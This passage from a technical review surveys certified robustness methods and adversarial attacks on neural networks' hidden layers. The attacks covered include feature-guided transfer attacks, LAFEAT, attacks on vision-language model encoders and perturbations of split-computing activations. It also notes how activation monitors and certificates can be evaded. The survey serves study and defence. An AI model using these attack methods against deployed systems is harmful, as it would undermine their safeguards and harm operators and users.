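Fan and Li explain that COLT's regions are zonotopes, in which each hidden number is a linear formula in shared variables. In the two-number network, the hidden numbers a and b would both be 1 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1. The output, 6a − 5b, is then also 1 + 0.5e. It stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so the proof succeeds. Like CROWN, the zonotope preserves the relationship between a and b and covers only the diagonal.

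In 2020, COLT reached 60.5% certified robustness and 78.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255. The best competing method at the time reached 54.0% and 71.5%. At 8/255, the figures Fan and Li quote for COLT correspond to 27.5% certified robustness and 51.7% clean accuracy, so AdvIBP certified more images at the larger radius despite its cruder interval bounds. According to the notes to Balunovic and Vechev's code, certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

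A verifier still has to check the finished network, because withstanding the adversary in training does not prove that the network is robust. Fan and Li added latent adversarial examples to their own method. When the relaxation was loose, strong examples were easy to find and lay far from the edge of the region. They concluded that training on such examples does not by itself make the relaxation more precise, and that training also has to minimise the proven bound.

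Latent adversarial examples can be easy to find. In the two-number network with ε = 0.5, g gives the wrong class wherever b is more than 1.2 times a. This region covers about 34% of the box, so about one random guess in three finds a latent adversarial example, even though no permitted input is adversarial.

### Smoothing protects the layer that receives the noise

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f most often gives to x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. *RRISE* (2026) states the certified ℓ2 radius as

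R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where p_A is the probability of the winning class, which must exceed one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and the winning class has a probability of 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The verifier has to estimate p_A by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. With up to 100,000 samples per image, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) notes that smoothing still scales better than convex relaxations, though it also adds computation every time the model is used.

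The formula depends only on how f classifies noisy inputs, so it contains no information about g. In the two-number network at x = 1, the probability of the positive class is Φ(1/σ), so the formula gives the true radius, R = 1, for any σ. But if an attacker adds a suitable δ just longer than 0.128 to the hidden state of every noisy copy, each output falls by slightly more than 1 and the vote becomes negative.

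Smoothing gives guarantees against changes in the space where noise is added. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes noise on the test input, the training data and the model's parameters. It uses parameter noise to certify that small changes to the weights in later training will not destroy a model's abilities. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) adds noise to the input and bounds how far the smoothed features can turn away from the clean ones. This is a guarantee about h, but an attacker who overwrites the features directly bypasses it.

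To certify g, the noise has to enter at the hidden layer. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, let the part after the cut vote on h(x) + ξ. The standard argument then gives a hidden radius:

R_z = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. No vector shorter than R_z, added to h(x) before the noise, can change the smoothed prediction. This is precisely a certificate against a direct hidden-layer attack, but Zeng and colleagues call it "frustratingly useless" on its own, since attackers usually alter inputs. They wanted a faster input certificate, and noise that enters halfway through the network has fewer layers to pass through.

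They therefore convert the hidden radius R_z into an input radius. If the encoder h has Lipschitz constant L, inputs less than R_z/L apart have hidden states less than R_z apart, so the input radius is R_z/L. In the two-number network, the hidden radius is 0.128 and the input radius is 0.09, the same as in the Lipschitz proof.

A large L would make the input radius very small, so Zeng and colleagues built their encoders from orthogonal convolutions and the GroupSort activation function, which sorts the values within small groups. These encoders have L = 1, so the two radii are equal, and the input radii in their experiments are also certified budgets for a direct attack at the noisy layer. In the networks below, half or nearly half of the shortcut blocks were orthogonal. The ImageNet radii and times come from a sample with one image per class.

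| Data and noise level | Place of the noise | Average certified radius | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | Input | 0.472 | 80.8% | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | Hidden layer | 0.444 | 77.6% | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | Input | 1.166 | 71.9% | 87.7 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | Hidden layer | 1.063 | 68.5% | 48.1 |

Moving the cut deeper, so that 13 of the 18 blocks in the CIFAR-10 network were orthogonal, reduced the time to 6.1 seconds but lowered the average radius to 0.387 and accuracy to 71.3%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are harder to train and less expressive.

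The certificate applies only if the system adds fresh noise after the attacker has changed the layer. It also covers changes made earlier, inside the encoder, because the remaining encoder layers cannot make them larger, but it does not cover changes made after the noise is added. Comparing hidden radii across networks requires care because they depend on the scale of the activations. If the encoder multiplied all its outputs by ten and the noise grew with them, the hidden radius would be ten times larger, but so would every distance between activations.

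*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) proposes a defence for language models that is analogous to smoothing. The defence makes several noisy copies of the prompt's embeddings and combines the outputs. It adds noise only to the user's part of the prompt, on the assumption that an attacker cannot change the system prompt or the conversation template. That assumption may not hold for an attacker who can write embeddings directly.

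### Guarantees limited to states that inputs produce

Two methods introduced in the previous section are stated in terms of hidden activations but leave out most of what a direct attacker can do. The first is the knowledge continuity of Sun and colleagues, which averages the change in loss per unit of hidden distance over pairs of examples. Let κ be an upper bound on that average, and A a set of reference examples. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a random example from the data whose hidden state lies within δ of A,

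P(loss deviates by more than η) ≤ κδ / (η · (1 − P(A)))

The deviation is the average difference between the example's loss and the losses of other examples. If κ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and A contains a fifth of the data, the probability is at most 0.02/0.4, or 5%.

This probability is taken over natural data. Sun and colleagues point out that a language model's hidden space has a lot of "dead space" that no input reaches, and that their bound deliberately gives it no weight. Even among reachable states, an attacker would pick from the worst 5% instead of drawing at random.

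The measure does have some value as a diagnostic for input attacks. Averaged over a model's hidden layers, it explained 35% of the variation between language models in how often TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, succeeded on film reviews. When Sun and colleagues penalised it in training, the language model BERT's accuracy under that attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1%.

Hadad and colleagues prove a stricter result, but for circuits, the small parts of a network that interpretability researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by overwriting all other activations with zeros or averages and checking that the output hardly changes. Hadad and colleagues replace this check with a proof that covers a continuous region of images. They feed a fixed image to a copy of the circuit, connect it to the full network, which supplies the other activations, and run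 a version of CROWN on the pair.

On CIFAR-10, only 46.4% of the circuits that passed the test with zeros and 33.3% of those that passed with averages also held over the whole region. A search that required the proof at every step found circuits of about the same size that all held, but it averaged 90 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second. Every replacement value came from a permitted image, so the failures did not require extreme activations.

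### Network sizes and language-model activations

The methods differ as much in scale as in coverage.

| Certificate | Hidden states covered | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Fan and Li) | Every point in a box | Small convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 |
| Lipschitz bounds by design (Hu and colleagues) | A ball at every layer | Billion-parameter image classifiers |
| Latent smoothing (Zeng and colleagues) | A ball at the noisy layer | WideResNet34 for ImageNet |
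| Knowledge continuity (Sun and colleagues) | States of natural data, on average | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters |
| Patching-robust circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Activations from permitted inputs | Small residual network for CIFAR-10 |

The Lipschitz networks reached their current scale only recently. Hu and colleagues note that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters and improved little when made larger. In 2018, CROWN could compute bounds for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while an exact solver could need several hours for 300 neurons.

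*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that verifiers for Transformers can now handle models the size of GPT-2. The paper itself applies interval bounds to language-processing networks that carry a hidden state from token to token. Long texts remain a problem for the more precise methods. In one of the paper's tests, CROWN's certified radius fell to a tenth of its size when the distance between tokens grew from 1 to 64, and a refined version, α-CROWN, ran out of memory at a distance of 16.

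Lipschitz bounds have not proved practical for language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter Transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 10, and the model predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With a constant that large, a certified radius would be far smaller than floating-point rounding error.

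Certificates for full-size language models mostly cover changes to the text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a detector will still recognise a harmful prompt after an attacker replaces some tokens or adds a suffix. The method uses a million random samples per prompt, and a full set of certificates for 50 prompts takes about two weeks on eight H800 processors. Like other certificates for text, these give no radius for the activations.

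Some work from 2026 certifies internal quantities, but on a much smaller scale or against weaker disturbances. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds properties of the attention layers, such as which tokens receive the most attention, over a neighbourhood of an input. Its bounds remain meaningful for a model with 265,000 parameters. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) bounds how far the output of one module of a language model shifts when its input changes. This bound is probabilistic and covers random disturbances, which are much milder than a δ chosen to do harm.

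*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has the certificate that most closely matches a direct attack on hidden representations. Among other checks, it uses a solver to test whether a circuit's decision stays the same under every perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball at a chosen point inside the model. Input certificates do not give this guarantee. However, the method applies to circuits extracted for specific tasks, and the paper explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

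The detector for hidden instructions in *Beyond Over-Refusal* has an exact certified radius in the hidden space of a full language model, and its training widens the gap between harmless texts and the alarm threshold. But the detector measures only one direction, so an attacker can move the hidden state any distance at right angles to it without changing the score, and the language model may respond quite differently to the new state. The certificate therefore covers only the detector. None of the other methods certifies a radius within which a full-size chat model's replies are safe from a direct attack.

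## Experiments with input attacks that aim at hidden features

Few networks in use have a robustness certificate, so most evidence about their robustness comes from attacks. Researchers first built feature-guided input attacks to see how far a small change to an image could move its hidden representation. Later they used these attacks to fool networks they could not inspect and to test defences.

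### Giving one image the hidden representation of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from two unrelated photographs, a source x_s (say, a car) and a guide x_g (say, a dog). They searched for an image that stays close to the source in its pixels but matches the guide at a chosen hidden layer:

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

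This objective doesn't use a class label. Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, with ε = 10/255. At the last hidden layer before the class scores, the altered images were on average 12% as far from the guide as the source images were. At an early convolutional layer, with the same ε, they were still 66% as far. For 100 random source-guide pairs matched at the last hidden layer, the network never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's.

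The resulting hidden states also look natural. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the hidden states of real images, and in further tests the altered states were typical of those around them. The hidden states of ordinary adversarial images, which are optimised only for a wrong label, were less typical of their neighbours. A monitor that looks for unusual activations would therefore have little to detect at the layer the attacker has matched.

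Sabour and colleagues tested two explanations for the weakness. One was that networks are too linear, so many tiny pixel changes add up. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search, but the result never came closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance. The other was that training creates the weakness. On an untrained CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, the attack again reached 12% of the original distance. This suggests that the architecture is one cause. The attack worked less well on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it often needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible.

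CaffeNet's input has 154,587 numbers and its last hidden layer only 4,096, so an input ball has far more directions than it needs to fill a region of that layer. The experiment shows that the region an attacker can reach through the input can extend almost to the hidden state of an unrelated photograph. This does not undermine certificates, because an image that changes class within 10/255 has no valid certificate with that radius.

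*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extended the method to arbitrary targets, including vectors that do not come from any image. Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack, described earlier, uses the same kind of matching.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

Sabour and colleagues built images on one network, and other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, though usually not as the guide image's class. The Intermediate Level Attack is designed to produce this kind of transfer between networks, which was a by-product in Sabour and colleagues' work.

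The attack takes the hidden displacement of an existing adversarial image, v = h(x_adv) − h(x), as its guide direction. In Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, the search is for a new image x′ that solves

maximise (h(x′) − h(x)) · v subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

This dot product is the projection onto the guide direction v, up to a constant factor. If v = (3, 4), a displacement of (6, 8) points exactly along v and scores 50. A displacement of (9, 7) is about 15 degrees off but longer, and scores 55, while (4, −3) is at right angles to v and scores zero. The attack can therefore give up some accuracy of direction for extra length. A much longer displacement at a hidden layer may need no larger change to the pixels, whereas extra length at the input would make the change more visible, and ε limits its size.

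In the original 2018 version, Huang and colleagues used separate terms for length and direction, with an adjustable weight. They built attack images on ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 classifier, limiting changes to about four colour steps out of 255, and tested them on three other networks. All four networks were about 95% accurate on clean images. The table gives their accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The last row is the baseline, I-FGSM, which repeats gradient-sign steps on the output loss much as PGD does.

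| Layer targeted in ResNet18 | ResNet18 | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| First group of blocks | 15.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Second group | 12.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Third group | 7.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Fourth group | 5.5% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| Final scores | 6.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
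| None (I-FGSM) | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Targeting the third group lowered accuracy on the other networks by 17 to 22 points more than I-FGSM did, although the images fooled ResNet18 itself slightly less often. The simpler projection loss gave almost the same figures. But it gained only three to seven points over I-FGSM with momentum, which transfers better than plain I-FGSM.

An attacker can choose which layer to use without access to the target model. For each candidate layer, Huang and colleagues measured how much the attack increased the displacement throughout the source network. They then chose the latest layer at which the increase peaked. With I-FGSM as the baseline, this method selected the best layer for three of four source networks. For the fourth, the selected layer was within 1.3 points of the best.

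### Why a middle layer transfers best

In 2018 Huang and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task share their simple early features and diverge later, so the best layer to attack would be the last one whose features are still common to most networks. To support this, they attacked 256 channels of one ResNet18 layer separately. Attacking channels whose activations varied more across the dataset produced images that transferred better to GoogLeNet. They took high variance as a sign of information that networks share, which is plausible but indirect.

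In the 2019 paper, Huang and colleagues reasoned that the ideal guide direction would be that of an image that fools as many networks as possible, and they estimated it with an image that fooled all four of their networks. The angle between this direction and the one from I-FGSM shrank with depth, so the I-FGSM direction is a more reliable guide at later layers. The rest of the network is also closer to linear there, so a long push in one direction is more likely to cross the decision boundary.

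The trend reverses in the final layers. The source network's decision boundary is almost exactly flat there, but the boundary that many networks share probably is not. A perturbation that works well on the source network therefore works less well on the others.

Two experiments fit this account. When the attack used the image that fooled all four networks as its guide, transfer improved greatly at early layers but little at late ones. The other experiment added three layers to the end of ResNet18, and performance fell off less at late layers when the added layers included nonlinear activation functions. Both experiments test the explanation rather than provide a usable attack, since building the improved guide requires access to the victim networks. They also cover only a few convolutional networks.

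### LAFEAT: hidden classifiers against defended networks

Adversarial training can leave a network whose output hardly responds to small changes in the image, which gives PGD little gradient to follow. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) suspected that the hidden layers of some defended networks still responded strongly. They attached a small classifier to each block of layers. Each classifier averages every feature map to a single number and computes class scores from the averages. They trained these classifiers without changing the defended network.

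The attack then takes gradient steps on a mixture of two sets of scores:

β · (scores from a hidden layer) + (1 − β) · (final scores)

The attack divides each set of scores by the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, which keeps the gradient from vanishing, and searches over several values of β. Once the hidden classifier misclassifies the image, the attack uses only the final scores. The image always stays inside the permitted ball, and a success counts only if the original network misclassifies it. The block just before the output was usually the weakest.

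Yu and colleagues attacked 20 published CIFAR-10 defences at a radius of about 8/255. The table compares the accuracy each defence's developers reported with its accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest standard attack of the time, and under a version of LAFEAT with a smaller computing budget than AutoAttack's.

| Defence | Clean | Reported under attack | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
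| Manifold regularisation | 90.8% | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 93.3% | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% | 35.2% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Polytope conformity loss | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

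Under LAFEAT, manifold regularisation lost almost all of its reported robustness, and neural level sets lost half. Methods closer to plain adversarial training, such as TRADES, lost at most a few percentage points. However, AutoAttack, which does not use hidden features, had already revealed nearly all of these losses. LAFEAT reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 20 defences, but by less than a quarter of a percentage point on 13 of them. The largest difference was 2.3 points, for the stylized defence.

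Hidden features also account for only part of that advantage. LAFEAT includes a new loss, a schedule of shrinking steps and a separate search for each wrong class. Together, these three changes beat AutoAttack on nine of 14 defences, and adding the hidden classifiers raised this to all 14. The clearest benefit was speed, as LAFEAT needed between 4 and 160 steps on four defences to match what one of AutoAttack's components achieved with 100 steps and ten restarts.

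Manifold regularisation kept 77.7% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the usual output loss. A defence tested only this way can seem far more robust than it is. Attacks that use hidden-layer gradients reveal the overestimate, but so do attacks with better output losses and AutoAttack's random search, which uses no gradients. The experiment supports testing with varied attacks more than it supports Yu and colleagues' view that evaluating robustness requires looking inside the network.

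### Changing the hidden layer of an image generator

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, perturb a hidden layer directly, but in the attacker's own image generator. A decoder turns a short code z into an image. They split it into two parts, D₁ and D₂, and add a vector p between them:

x′ = D₂(D₁(z) + p)

The method searches for the image closest to the original that the classifier gets wrong. It changes features such as colour and shape, so the results differ from the originals in meaningful ways. One altered image, which an ImageNet classifier labelled as broccoli, shows a bird with a longer beak than in the original. The method works only on images that its decoder can produce.

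This attack also fooled a handwritten-digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. Čermák and Adam overstate this result when they conclude that adversarial training is vulnerable to the attack. The search starts from a misclassified image and keeps only misclassified ones, so it always succeeds, and no fixed radius limits the distance. Fooling the adversarially trained classifier took changes about one and a half times as large, in ℓ2 distance, as fooling an ordinary one. The attack's images may lie well outside the ball for which a defence was trained or certified.

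Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, also used a generator, which takes the target network's hidden features plus random noise and produces an adversarial image in one pass. They trained it against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and then tested the images on adversarially trained copies. The success rate was 43.2% against one copy, compared with 13.9% for an earlier generator that started from the image itself, and 23.5% against another, compared with 20.8%. Here too, training penalises large changes but sets no firm limit on them.

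### Later transfer attacks

Most later work on hidden-feature attacks has tried to make the attacks transfer between models. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) replaced the single guide direction with one estimated from all the steps of the baseline attack. Li and colleagues criticised the two-stage design because an attack that first fixes a guide and then lengthens the displacement inevitably drifts away from the guide, which can weaken the result. Their method, ILPD, optimises direction and length together.

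These methods were not tested under the same conditions until 2026, when Wang, Ge and colleagues reran more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. For the feature attacks, they used ResNet-50 to generate adversarial images from 1,000 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They then measured how often 13 models misclassified the images: ResNet-50 itself, seven other standard networks and five defences.

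The Intermediate Level Attack did about as well as MI-FGSM, a plain momentum attack that averaged 38.3%. The 2020 successor to the Intermediate Level Attack did slightly worse. ILPD averaged about 63%, and the newer P2FA and BFA averaged 69.3% and just over 71%. BFA estimates which features are specific to the source network and which are likely to be shared with other networks, and concentrates on the shared ones. Strongly disturbing a middle layer is evidently not enough by itself, and the choice of features matters a great deal.

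Results on the defended models varied widely.

| Defended model | Errors under MI-FGSM | Errors under BFA |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser (HGD) | 17.9% | 78.0% |
| Diffusion-based cleaning (DiffPure) | 13.3% | 26.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 27.4% | 33.0% |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 44.6% |

The denoiser looked strong against the momentum attack but failed against BFA. The adversarially trained model's error rate hardly changed under BFA, the better attack. That rate was already high, but it counts every wrong answer, so it may include photographs that the model would have misclassified anyway. DRA, which fine-tunes the attacker's source network before the attack, also transferred well without using feature guidance. It averaged 86.4% and raised the adversarially trained model's errors to 70.8%.

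The smoothed model's errors are consistent with its certificates. Each photograph has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by 16 steps puts the image at an ℓ2 distance of about 24 from the original. The ImageNet smoothing experiments described earlier certified average radii of around 1. BFA's images can therefore satisfy the benchmark's ℓ∞ limit and still lie far outside a radius of that size.

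### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a projector often converts these into the embedding space of a language model. An attacker can move these vectors continuously by making small changes to the pixels, which isn't possible with text.

In vision-language models, the vision encoder is a hidden stage that an attacker can target. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes gradients only through this encoder, not through the language model. The attack therefore needs much less memory and time, and it remained effective against several models. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) targets the next stage, the projector.

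*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses guide images to target an encoder's hidden features. The attacker chooses a caption that the victim model should produce, generates many images of it, and keeps those that best match the caption as guides. The attacker then alters the original picture, within an ℓ∞ limit, until its hidden features at several depths of CLIP, a public image-and-text model, resemble a weighted average of the guides' features. Further terms in the loss pull the picture's hidden features towards those of the caption.

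The attack uses several guides and layers to avoid overfitting to CLIP. *SGHA-Attack* reports better transfer than earlier methods to open and commercial models, including when the victim model's operator preprocesses images or tries to clean them. This threat is practical because the attacker does not need the victim model's weights or gradients.

Such attacks may not need so many parts. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined transfer attacks on models trained jointly on images and text. These attacks typically combine complicated losses with several rounds of changes to the picture and the caption. The researchers found that some interactions between image and text were counterproductive and some operations were unnecessary. Their simplified attack transferred better and ran faster in tests on four datasets and three tasks.

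## Experiments that perturb the hidden layers of image classifiers

The attacks in the previous section could produce only hidden states that some image also produces. A tester who changes a layer's activations directly can produce other states too, but has to decide how large a change to allow. Changes to images are usually limited to a few colour steps per pixel, while activations have no agreed limit. Two groups that set different limits reached opposite conclusions about whether hidden layers are easier to attack than inputs.

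### A budget measured from input attacks

Kumari and colleagues took classifiers that had already gone through adversarial training with PGD and tested the part after each cut. As mentioned earlier, they set the hidden budget at each layer i in proportion to the average displacement that input attacks cause there:

ε_i ∝ mean over test images of ‖h_i(x) − h_i(x_adv)‖∞

With the images unchanged, they ran PGD on the activations at that layer and measured the accuracy of the remaining sub-network, g_i.

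This rule bases the size of the hidden change on what input attacks cause at that layer, but it doesn't restrict the direction. In the two-number network from the theory sections, h(x) = (x, x) and g(a, b) = 6a − 5b, a hidden budget of 0.5 lets the attacker reach the harmful point (0.5, 1.5), which no input produces. A network can therefore fail this test and still have a valid input certificate. The formula also fixes the budget only up to a constant factor, and a larger constant would make every layer look weaker.

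On all five datasets, the sub-networks of the adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate under attack than the whole network. Accuracy generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then partly recovered in the last few layers before the class scores. Kumari and colleagues call the recovery peculiar and do not explain it. One plausible reason is that few layers remain to amplify a late perturbation.

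They also estimated how much each sub-network amplifies small changes. For every test image, they added noise at the cut and took the largest ratio of output change to hidden change. Adversarial training lowered this ratio for the whole network but did not consistently lower it for the sub-networks. This is possible because a small Lipschitz constant for the whole network does not imply small constants for its sub-networks. Random noise rarely points in the most sensitive direction, so the true constants may be much larger than these estimates.

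### Can an image exploit the weakness?

Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack searches for an image that reproduces a harmful hidden state. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 47.46%, while ordinary 10-step PGD lowered it to 47.41%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. Latent Attack had a clear advantage only on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it lowered accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD.

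Latent Attack worked best at the first hidden layer tested on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and at the second on CIFAR-10, even though the sub-networks became weaker at deeper layers. If images could easily reach the harmful states at deep layers, the attack should have gained most there. It didn't, which suggests that many of those states lie outside the reachable set, though the search may also have missed the best matching image. Yu and colleagues had more success near the output with LAFEAT, but LAFEAT needs only some displacement that a hidden classifier gets wrong, whereas Latent Attack has to match one particular vector.

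### Training the weak layers

Even if no image can exploit a weak sub-network, strengthening it may still help the whole classifier. Kumari and colleagues tested this with latent adversarial training, which later work carried over to language models. They started from an adversarially trained network and fine-tuned it for one to five further passes through the data. Each training step uses two attacks. PGD alters the input images and gives one loss, and a separate PGD run alters the activations at a chosen layer and gives another. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower a weighted sum:

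ω · (loss under the input attack) + (1 − ω) · (loss under the hidden attack)

On CIFAR-10 the best ω was 0.2, so the hidden attack had 80% of the weight. Two control methods used the same amount of fine-tuning. One continued ordinary adversarial training, and the other replaced the hidden attack with Gaussian noise. The table shows accuracy under an input PGD attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

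| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | Hidden noise | Hidden attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary → hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 87.3% → 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 22.4% | 27.0% | 60.4% → 60.9% |
| SVHN | 54.6% | 54.7% | 60.2% | 91.9% → 91.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.5% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 91.8% → 89.9% |
| MNIST | 93.8% | 93.6% | 94.2% | 98.4% → 98.4% |

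The comparison with noise shows that the direction of the disturbance to the hidden layer matters. Its quality also matters, since CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack reached only 48.8% when a single gradient step (FGSM) replaced PGD at that layer. Measuring the hidden budget in the ℓ2 norm instead of the ℓ∞ norm made little difference, with an accuracy of 53.5%.

The table shows the best-performing layer for each dataset, which could overstate the method's benefit. On CIFAR-10, though, picking one of four layers at random at each step gave 53.5%, so the gain doesn't depend on finding exactly the right layer. Training at deeper layers helped more, until the trend reversed near the end of the network. The layers where training helped most were roughly those with the weakest sub-networks in the earlier measurements. After training, most sub-networks also resisted direct attacks better.

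*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) extends the idea to several layers at once. Each chosen layer receives its own perturbation, computed from the gradient at that layer, and the effects accumulate through to the output. The paper derives an approximate formula for the penalty that these perturbations add to the training loss. The method is meant to improve the reliability of fast adversarial training, which saves time by using an input attack that needs much less computation than PGD.

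### The trained model under stronger attacks

Many defences that do well against PGD fail against stronger attacks, so Kumari and colleagues' result needed an independent check. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on 49 models from published defences, including Kumari and colleagues' defence. AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if all four of its attacks fail.

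Kumari and colleagues reported 53.04% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model against 100-step PGD. AutoAttack reduced this to 49.12%. One of its components, a variant of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically and tries nine wrong classes in turn, reduced it to 49.15% on its own. Accuracy was higher, at 58.20%, under the component that uses random search instead of gradients, so there is no sign that the model only appears robust because its gradients are obscured. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 13 of the 49 models by more than 10 points, compared with about 4 points for this one.

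The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04% in the same test, so the gap of about five points between the two models remained under the stronger attack. It is less clear how much of that gap comes from the hidden perturbations, because a ResNet-50 from a public code library, trained with ordinary adversarial training, reached 49.25% under AutoAttack with 87.03% clean accuracy, almost the same as Kumari and colleagues' model. The cleanest evidence for the method is still their own comparison, in which every version started from the same weights, but they ran it with PGD, not AutoAttack.

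Later defences have far surpassed this result. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides 76 downloadable CIFAR-10 models for this radius. Kumari and colleagues' model is not among them, but 71 of the 76 score above its 49.12%. Many of these use much larger networks or additional training data. All of these scores come from attacks on the input, so they don't measure how robust a model is to changes in its activations.

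### Attacks on compressed features

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about hidden layers in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*. They studied systems in which a mobile device runs the first layers and sends the activations to a server over a network, where an attacker could alter them. Such systems often include a bottleneck, a layer that compresses the activations into fewer numbers to save bandwidth.

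The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly, and counted how often an attack made the networks misclassify them. Of the ten attacks, four used gradients, three used only the class scores, and three used only the predicted class. Each attack had the same numerical budget whether it changed the input pixels or the hidden activations. In the ℓ∞ norm, for example, a budget of 0.01 allowed a change of up to 0.01 in every pixel value or every activation.

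On a ResNet152 with a bottleneck, every attack succeeded less often at the hidden layer than at the input. Success rates averaged about 87% at the input and 30% at the hidden layer, a difference of 57 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also tested six networks with a smaller budget of 0.003, using PGD in two norms and two gradient-free attacks, and found an average difference of 58 points.

Those six networks were three standard classifiers, each with and without a bottleneck. Averaging the published results for each group gives a success rate of 84% for input attacks in both groups. For hidden attacks, the average is 42% without a bottleneck and 9% with one.

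More compression did not always make the hidden layer harder to attack. N-Attack, which uses only the classifier's output scores, succeeded 84.5% of the time on the uncompressed hidden layer of ResNet152 with a perturbation budget of 0.01. A bottleneck of 12 channels reduced this to 47.1%, but one of three channels raised it to 60.3%. The narrowest bottleneck also lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 70.0%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a smaller layer leaves the attacker less room for perturbations, but too small a layer discards information the classifier needs.

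Some of the low success rates may reflect weak attacks. On the ResNet152 with a bottleneck and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, PGD changed 19.6% of predictions at the hidden layer, while N-Attack changed 61.8%. An attack with full access to the network should not do so much worse than one that uses only its output scores, unless the gradients are misleading. Zhang and colleagues left gradient attacks out of their comparison of compression methods for this reason. ℓ2 PGD also succeeded on about 60% of images at the hidden layer whether its budget was 0.003, 0.01 or 0.03, so the search had probably stalled.

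Averaging over ten attacks also differs from AutoAttack, which measures the worst case. A real attacker would use N-Attack. In the worst case, the hidden layer of this network still did better than the input, where two attacks succeeded every time, but the gap was 38 points instead of the 57 found by averaging.

### Why the two studies disagree

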